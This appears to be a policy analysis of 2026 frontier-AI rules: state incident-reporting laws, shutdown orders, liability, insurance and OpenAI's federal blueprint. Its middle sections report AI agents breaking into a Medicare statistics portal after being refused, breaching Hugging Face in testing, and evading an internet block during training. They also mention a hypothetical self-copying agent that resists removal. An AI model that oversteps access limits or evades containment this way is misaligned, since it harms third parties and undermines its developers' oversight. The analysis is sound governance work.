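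Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) is the source for the Illinois penalties. The three laws share their definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so a large developer that operates in all three states will probably follow the 72-hour deadline from 2027.

California also considered requiring audits. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended an earlier draft of SB 53 to delay them until 2030 so that the small AI auditing industry could grow, but the enacted law omitted them. Illinois will need qualified auditors two years sooner than the committee thought realistic, and no one yet knows whether there will be enough.

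### What California still has to decide

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines how to put SB 53 into practice. Thirteen writers led by Scott Singer produced the study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, and it appeared on 10 November. The title describes the law's approach, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies gain ways to check the companies' claims.

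A year after SB 53 passed, Ziosi and her co-authors found that California still had to make major decisions about which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a safety framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports by importance. These decisions affect how much anyone can learn from the law. For instance, if a framework can consist of a few general promises, the Attorney General will rarely be able to prove that a company broke one.

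The study calls SB 53 a critical first step and identifies three areas for further work. California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, and it has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also has to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which might make capabilities grow extremely fast. Annual audits would suit that situation poorly, because a company could train several generations of models between audits.

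Three of the study's writers, Singer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Ian Klaus, were assessing an approach they had helped to create, as they had also worked on the California Report, which first outlined it. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the study, has joined OpenAI. Another of the writers, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The study discloses these moves. They suggest that the pool of experts is small, which will also make independent auditors hard to find, but they do not show that the study's advice is biased.

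### The Medicare breach as a test

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After a website refused some of its requests, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened non-public files and created a small test file on the server. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the information the agent accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review found no evidence of access to patient records.

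The dates below come mainly from government emails and text messages that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes. They use Australian Eastern time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past agent activity |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
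| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's staff see the email in a daily check |
| 14 September | They start to confirm that the weakness is real |
| 15 September | The agency informs the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* gives the figure most people cite for the delay. The 84 days appear to run from the US date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. Measured in one time zone, the delay was just under 83 days.

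The breach was almost certainly not reportable under SB 53. The agent's conduct resembled a cyberattack without human oversight, which is one of the acts in the definition of catastrophic risk, but the damage was far below $1 billion and nobody was hurt. The fourth kind of critical safety incident requires a model to deceive its own developer. This agent got around the portal's blocks, but nothing published suggests that it deceived OpenAI. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadline would not have applied either, even if their laws had been in force.

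The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank based in Mumbai, proposes a global rule that would make developers report "serious" AI safety incidents within about 72 hours, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026). It is unclear whether the rule would cover the agent that broke into a government statistics portal after being refused access. The group is most concerned about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and sensitive defence systems, and a statistics portal is neither. Australia's deputy prime minister also called the impact relatively minor. But such a break-in is a serious warning even if the agent finds little of value.

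Suppose every rule had covered the breach, that the clock started on 12 August, and that OpenAI's email counted as the report.

| Rule | Was the breach reportable? | Deadline | Delay after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 15 days | Almost certainly not | 27 August | 14 days |
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | Almost certainly not | 15 August | 26 days |
| Strategic Foresight Group, about 72 hours | Unclear | 15 August | 26 days |

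OpenAI would have missed all of these deadlines. But about 54 of the 83 days passed before its security team recorded the breach, and a deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened that period. OpenAI found the breach in a review it began after the July attack on Hugging Face. A rule requiring developers to make weekly checks of the logs of agents with internet access might therefore have saved more time than a shorter reporting deadline.

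A 72-hour rule also needs an official contact who can recognise an urgent report and act on it. SB 53 would have sent the report to an office in California, which would not have had to tell Australia. OpenAI wrote to the right agency but used a public inbox that also received hoaxes, and staff took almost 36 hours to see the message.

The notice was useful even though the harm was small. Australia's minister for government services asked for the data to be moved from the old portal to a better-protected platform. A better rule would require developers to tell any organisation whose systems their model enters without permission, however little damage it does. Officials would receive more reports of minor events, so they would need a quick way to pick out the important ones.

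### Objections and replies

Disclosure does not by itself make a model safer. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance and finds only partial or vague alignment. A developer could openly accept a high level of risk and still comply. Defenders can reply that SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and that outsiders can compare published frameworks and expose the weak ones. Such comparisons have already found large gaps, but publishing them does not oblige a company to fix them, so disclosure is better as a basis for later rules than as a replacement for them.

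Companies also choose much of what they test. SB 53 lets each large developer define its own thresholds, so one could test thoroughly for biological weapons and barely examine whether its agents try to avoid monitoring. A regulator could publish a minimum set of tests and let developers add others, but a fixed set would go out of date, and developers might train their models to do well on it. Outside testers who choose their own tests would help with both problems, a good reason to give them legal protection, which SB 53 does not provide.

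Auditors have a different weakness because the companies they examine pay them. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but a developer still chooses its auditor and can hire another the next year. If only five large developers need audits, an auditor that loses one loses a fifth of its possible clients, which gives it a reason to be lenient. A state agency could instead assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. To collect the money, legislators could follow New York, which already charges large developers for the cost of administering its law.

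Some reports could help attackers. If OpenAI had published the details of the Medicare weakness before Services Australia fixed it, criminals could have used the same method. All three states allow companies to redact published documents and keep incident reports out of public records. OpenAI published its own procedure on 16 September, along with six reports of misaligned behaviour. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, and that the Medicare breach was not among the six.

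Secrecy is justified while a weakness remains open, but harder to defend once it is fixed. The emails released in Australia show that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready, so governments as well as companies may prefer to wait. Researchers will not learn much from anonymous annual totals. If California receives three reports in a year, publishing that number will not explain what went wrong in each case. Developers could tell the affected organisation at once and publish a technical account after a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless a regulator agrees that the danger remains.

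The narrow scope of these laws weakens the claim that they help with both kinds of risk. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) accurately describes SB 53 as focused on catastrophic risk. A thousand separate voice-cloning frauds would produce no incident report. Supporters answer that other laws already deal with fraud, discrimination and privacy, and that a short list of duties is easier to enforce. Bommasani and colleagues also thought existing regulators could handle some of the harms that incident reports reveal, without new AI-specific powers.

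That is a reasonable answer about punishment, but it leaves a gap in the evidence, because a court can convict a fraudster without anyone learning how often criminals use a particular voice-cloning tool. The developer can see how people use the tool, and banks can see the losses, but neither can see both. Reporting every case of such a common harm within 72 hours would overwhelm officials. It would be more practical for developers to report every three months how many accounts they had closed for fraud, and for banks to report their customers' losses from cloned voices over the same period.

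## Who can stop a model and who pays for harm

A government that learns from an audit or incident report that a model is dangerous needs a way to act. British regulators can neither test a model before its release nor block the release, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. California cannot order an immediate shutdown, and US federal officials depend largely on companies' cooperation. Proposed remedies range from orders to halt a model to lawsuits after it has caused harm. They differ mainly in how early someone can act and what happens to a company that refuses to comply.

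### The UK committee's five approaches

In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee sets out five approaches and suggests the UK may need all of them because each has limits. The table applies them to voice-cloning fraud, which is already common, and to an AI agent that copies itself across the internet and resists removal, which nobody has yet had to deal with. The assessments in the table are inferences.

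| Approach | Voice-cloning fraud | A self-copying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for known risks | Strong, because a rule can name the steps banks and toolmakers must take | Weak until legislators identify the risk |
| Duty on developers to prevent harm | Useful where a developer could have foreseen the misuse | Strong, if someone can enforce the duty before the harm |
| Digital rights | Give victims a remedy | Little use until there are victims |
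| Criminal offences for misuse | Punish the fraudsters whom police catch | Deter people who would release one on purpose, but do not prevent accidents |
| International convention | Helps police work across borders | Could reach developers abroad if their governments sign |

A general duty to prevent harm applies to the widest range of harms. British employers already have a duty to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, and it applies to machines that did not exist when Parliament passed the law in 1974. A similar duty on AI developers would cover a new kind of attack without another statute. But it is hard to decide what a reasonable developer should have done about a danger with no record of past incidents. If only a court hearing a claim for damages decides this, it will rule too late to protect the people already hurt.

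Digital rights work best for harms to identifiable people. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason, and prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people. A worker flagged this way could challenge the decision. But the committee found that people often do not know AI has affected them, so many would never bring a claim.

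The business committee wants a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, to enforce the rules. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept and the institute would supply the technical evidence. The regulator could pause high-risk training and testing as well as keep a model off the market. The power to pause training and testing is important because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Keeping the regulator separate from the institute also makes sense, since developers may be less open with scientists who can punish them for what they find.

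The committee also asks for stronger safeguards when a release cannot be reversed and for clearer rules about who in the AI supply chain is responsible for harm. A significant change in a system's abilities or use would trigger a new assessment.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a partial answer on 30 November, twelve days after the committee published its report. According to IBTimes UK, he proposed four guardrails: human control of AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and benefits for the public. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. But cooperation remains voluntary, since he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations. He does not appear to have promised a bill or a power to halt models.

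### Orders to halt a model

The European Commission has the strongest powers among the frameworks compared here. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

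These powers have been in force for only a few months, so there is little evidence of how readily the Commission will use them. They also mainly cover what companies sell in Europe. The power to withdraw a model from the market would have little effect if a company used that model only in its own laboratory in California.

In November, Governor Newsom published recommendations from a state agency and four outside experts, summarised in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under these, California officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human input. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain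 a system itself.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes how an order would work:

1. Officials need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model.
2. They choose the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat.
3. The order takes effect at once, but the developer can ask a court to suspend it while a judge reviews the case.
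4. Officials lift the order when the danger has passed, and the state's Office of Emergency Services investigates what went wrong.

This design sensibly addresses the fear that one official could close a company's main product on a hunch. It would not help with an incident that nobody has noticed. OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare breach about 54 days after it happened, so no official could have ordered a halt while the agent was inside the portal. The experts would also require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, which matters as much as the legal power to order it. None of this is law, and the legislature would have to approve it.

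Placing officials inside the companies is one way to notice trouble sooner. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the US proposal that would also have the government define hazard levels, calls for permanent federal examiners modelled on those in large banks and nuclear power plants. It notes that the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories to oversee work as it happens. An examiner could question a test environment's internet connection before the test began, rather than months later in an annual audit.

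Experience with banks is a reason for caution, though. US regulators had examiners working inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis, and the banks still took risks that nearly ruined them. Examiners need the skill to recognise a problem and a superior who will act on their reports.

### What companies stopped by choice

OpenAI's decisions in August and September show how much a company can stop without being ordered to. After the attack on Hugging Face, it halted some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the pause covered training meant for products and lasted two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

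A broader pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an agent that got around a block on internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools. Days later, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

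On 29 September, President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Forbes's *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

| Measure | What it stopped or could stop | Who decides | If the company refuses |
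|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of training for products, and one large run until 28 August | OpenAI | Training goes on |
| OpenAI's September pause | Work in which its most capable models used tools | OpenAI | The work goes on |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release in October | OpenAI | The release goes ahead, though the Commission could restrict it in the EU |
| White House accord | No particular model or training run | Each company | No legal penalty |
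| EU AI Act | Availability of a model in the EU | European Commission | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California's proposed shutdown power | A model that poses an imminent catastrophe | State officials, subject to a judge | The company is in breach of a legal order |

If OpenAI had refused to pause, California's Attorney General might have had a case under SB 53, but would have had to prove that continuing broke a specific commitment in the company's safety framework. The penalty would have been a minor expense for a company spending billions on computing.

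The pauses were still useful. OpenAI stopped the affected run without waiting for a hearing, and its engineers knew more about the fault than any official could have learned in the same time. Pausing meant giving up weeks of work and a product launch. However, OpenAI also decides when the danger has passed. It said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and no outsider has to agree. A competitor's release could influence that judgement, as it did when Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

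The accord restrains companies less than the pauses do. A company could sign it, appoint an auditor and a board committee, and still release the same models on the same dates. The accord could help if the auditors publish their findings, because customers and investors could then react to them.

### Why the threat of a lawsuit deters too little

Governments could leave these decisions to companies and make them pay for any harm. A developer that expected to pay the full cost of an accident would have good reason to prevent it, and officials wouldn't have to understand the technology. Courts already handle ordinary losses this way. CalMatters reports that California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks its agents carried out.

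Liability fails when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. If a firm is worth $50 billion and its model causes $500 billion of damage, the victims can recover at most a tenth of their losses. If *p* is the yearly chance of an accident, *L* the damage and *W* what the firm is worth, society's expected yearly loss is *p* × *L*, but the firm's is only *p* × min(*L*, *W*).

Suppose a safeguard costs $200 million a year and lowers the chance of that accident by 0.1 percentage points. It saves society $500 million a year on average, so it is well worth buying. But it saves the firm only $50 million, because the firm could never pay more than $50 billion in damages. A firm that considered only its own liability would not buy it. A higher stock-market value would help less than it seems to, because that value depends on future profits, which might vanish after a disaster.

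A fine for missing safeguards, imposed before any accident, can work better than unlimited liability afterwards. If the same firm faced a $1 billion fine for operating without the safeguard and had a 30% chance of being caught each year, its expected fine would be $300 million a year, and buying the safeguard would be cheaper. This is a strong argument for inspections and for fines as large as the EU's, even in a country with good courts.

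Liability has other gaps. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. A small employer that buys a recruitment tool might have to compensate a rejected applicant, even though only the developer could have found the bias in the model. In the United States, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* warns that legal protections written for conventional weapons can shield AI companies when their models fail in military use. Liability also offers no remedy for human extinction, since no court would be left to award damages.

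Gabriel Weil argues in the online magazine AI Frontiers that developers should have to carry liability insurance, because insurers would then risk their own capital on their assessment of a model. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has more reason to be strict than an auditor whom the developer pays. But insurers have limited funds. If they covered the first $100 billion of a $500 billion accident, the victims would still bear most of the loss. Lloyd's already declines to cover severe state-backed cyberattacks, so some insurers might also refuse to cover the worst AI risks.

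Insurers also need some idea of what they might have to pay. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Officials might describe an attack in which AI agents shut down hospital networks in ten cities for a week. Each insurer would then work out which of its policies would pay and how much.

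Even if the attack never happened, a government could use the results to learn which industries were uninsured and to set how much insurance a developer must carry, instead of guessing. The estimates would probably be too low, because they would leave out losses that nobody insures, such as a patient's lost years of life.

The exercise is much better at estimating the size of a loss than its probability. Suppose insurers agreed that an accident would cost $500 billion. A fair yearly charge for the risk would be $50 million if the accident had a 0.01% chance of happening each year, but $5 billion if the chance were 1%. Both probabilities are well within the range that experts dispute. Carpenter's proposal would therefore settle the size of the loss, which is one of the two numbers a regulator needs, and could do so before a disaster.

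### What OpenAI's blueprint recommends

OpenAI wants the US government to be well informed about frontier models but to leave release decisions to developers. Its June 2026 blueprint has three parts. First, Congress would turn the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national law, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". The duties would include evaluating severe risks, undergoing annual audits, and protecting unreleased model weights and whistleblowers. States could no longer regulate the same risks, but they could still make rules on subjects such as children's safety.

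The second part would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before releasing them publicly. CAISI could recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed the legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

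CAISI would also certify private assessors to periodically examine the largest developers, including the models they use internally. The assessors would start by helping to track recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI thinks may become the defining safety problem of the next decade.

In the third part, on resilience, OpenAI calls for more investment in defences against cyberattacks and disease, tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, and a ban on unevaluated frontier systems in federal agencies. On liability, it says only that the law should preserve accountability for severe harms and give no blanket exemptions.

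The plan would add duties for OpenAI, including federal tests that no state law requires. But companies would have to report only critical incidents involving "deployed models", and the agents that broke into Hugging Face over the summer were still being tested. A similar break-in might therefore not have to be reported, although a regulator could decide that internal use counts as deployment, which the blueprint does not define.

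### Khan's criticism of the blueprint

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, examined the blueprint provision by provision two weeks after OpenAI published it. She calls it one of the first comprehensive frameworks from a frontier developer and considers some parts ready to use, especially the disclosure rules. Her main objection is that Congress could override the state laws on the day it passed a federal one, but testing methods and qualified assessors would take years to develop. In the meantime, developers might face neither set of rules. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI had shown it could do the work.

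She also objects to the role the blueprint gives to recursive self-improvement. In her reading, it makes AI policy a matter of national security, with the established companies as indispensable partners rather than firms to regulate. OpenAI acknowledges that there is no agreed way to measure such self-improvement and asks CAISI to develop measures with the developers. Until those measures exist, a duty to monitor progress cannot bind anyone.

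That criticism is right about the final measure but slightly understates what a regulator could do in the meantime. Officials can count what goes into the process. California's experts, according to CalMatters, want developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. If a company's figure rose from 5% to 40% of its research computing in a year, an examiner would know what to investigate, even though nobody could calculate from the figure how much better the company's next model would be. Auditors can also verify this figure much more easily than a company's own impression of its progress.

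Khan thinks the plan's soundness depends heavily on the missed-deadline rule, which gives developers the most freedom when CAISI is busiest. Suppose CAISI has three teams that each need 60 days to evaluate a model, and the deadline is also 60 days. If five companies submit models in the same week, two of the models can go on sale untested. She suggests a limited extension instead. With another 60 days, the teams could test all five.

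Funding makes this a practical problem. Khan took a draft House bill to imply about $100 million a year. In November, Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) put the US body's allocation at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By then the US body had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

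Her critique also raises the question, which OpenAI does not address, of whether governments should assess frontier models themselves instead of certifying private assessors. Governments usually certify private assessors when there is too much work for officials, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors could handle that number, and they would have better access to classified information and take no fees from the companies they assess.

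Anthropic's framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Khan compares this to aviation, where a regulator certifies aircraft. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could publish a finding that its model was dangerous and still release the model the next day. The main deterrent would be the threat of a lawsuit, which is least effective against the largest harms.

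### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture means that an industry comes to control the body meant to regulate it. The blueprint's details are stronger evidence for this charge than the fact that a company wrote it. Developers would supply the measurements of self-improvement and help design the methods for judging them. Khan considers this a more lasting source of influence than the law, since whoever shapes the benchmark also shapes what counts as dangerous. CAISI would also have to recruit from the companies, because few other people have the necessary skills, but the blueprint has no rules on conflicts of interest or on waiting periods before staff return to industry.

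The blueprint's ban on overlapping state laws looks more significant after California's November proposals. If Congress had adopted the blueprint in June, the ban would probably have prevented the state from creating an emergency shutdown power or capping self-improvement, and federal officials would not have gained either power. OpenAI would have faced more paperwork and testing, but there would have been less chance that anyone could order it to stop.

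There are also substantial arguments against the charge. OpenAI proposes duties for itself that it could have opposed, and a single national standard would benefit the public as well as companies. Industry has to contribute to the tests because its engineers understand the models best. The largest companies also disagree about whether the government should be able to block a release, so they do not share one plan.

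Stricter rules can also benefit established companies. If the tests and audits for a frontier model cost $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales but 0.1% for one with $20 billion. Khan describes such requirements as a tollbooth for a start-up about to become a frontier developer. OpenAI says it does not want the law to entrench today's industry structure, but it does not specify the threshold or who would pay.

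The blueprint creates conditions in which capture would be easy, but it does not prove that OpenAI has captured anyone, and Congress has not adopted it. Khan recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content. California's experts also suggest that officials could assign auditors to companies. At a state Senate hearing the month before, a METR employee had described "soft pressure" on auditors to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters.

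### Developers abroad and models that anyone can copy

Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concedes that this puts them beyond the UK's jurisdiction. A British regulator could stop a company from selling a model in Britain, but it could not send an inspector to a data centre in Texas or order a laboratory in Hangzhou to pause its training. The EU faces the same limit, though its market of about 450 million people gives foreign developers a better reason to comply.

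Open-weight models are even harder to stop, because a shutdown order cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded. The committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly release models this way, and that their low price will probably speed their spread. Khan points out that incident reporting also fails, because a developer cannot see what happens on someone else's computer.

Regulators therefore have to act before the weights are public. They could require a developer to offer a powerful model on its own servers for several months before releasing the weights. If criminals found a way to misuse it, the developer could still correct the fault or decide to keep the weights private. This would delay researchers and small companies that depend on open models, so it is easier to justify for a model that has come close to a dangerous threshold than for every release.

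Governments can also influence foreign developers through what they buy. OpenAI's plan would bar US agencies from using any frontier system, domestic or foreign, without a recognised safety evaluation. A foreign company that wanted government contracts would then have to cooperate with an evaluation. This would protect the agencies' own systems, but not a hospital or bank that installs an unevaluated model, and it would not stop criminals from using one.

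Only agreements between governments could reach the developers themselves. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027. The business committee asks ministers to publish their negotiating objectives within three months, covering access to models, incident reports and high-risk releases. It also says the government should not delay safeguards at home while it negotiates. That is wise, because the talks' success depends heavily on the US government, and the Associated Press reports that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

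Many governments would also struggle to carry out an agreement if they signed one. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries against 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most did relatively well on institutions, such as having a body responsible for AI, but worse on technical evaluation, checking compliance and holding anyone to account.

Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. The same was true of arrangements for controlling deployment and limiting AI systems' permissions, and for governing data, supply chains and open-source software. There were also clear gaps in emergency response and joint cross-border exercises. If a dangerous agent spread across borders, many governments might have no tested way to warn their neighbours, even if they had an AI office.

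The World Internet Conference warns against treating these results as a ranking, and the 24 countries may not represent the rest of the world. Public documents can also mislead, because a country may have a good emergency plan that it keeps secret or a published plan that nobody has rehearsed. A better test would be an exercise in which officials in several countries receive a simulated warning about a downloaded model and see how long it takes to find the hospitals, banks and power companies running it.
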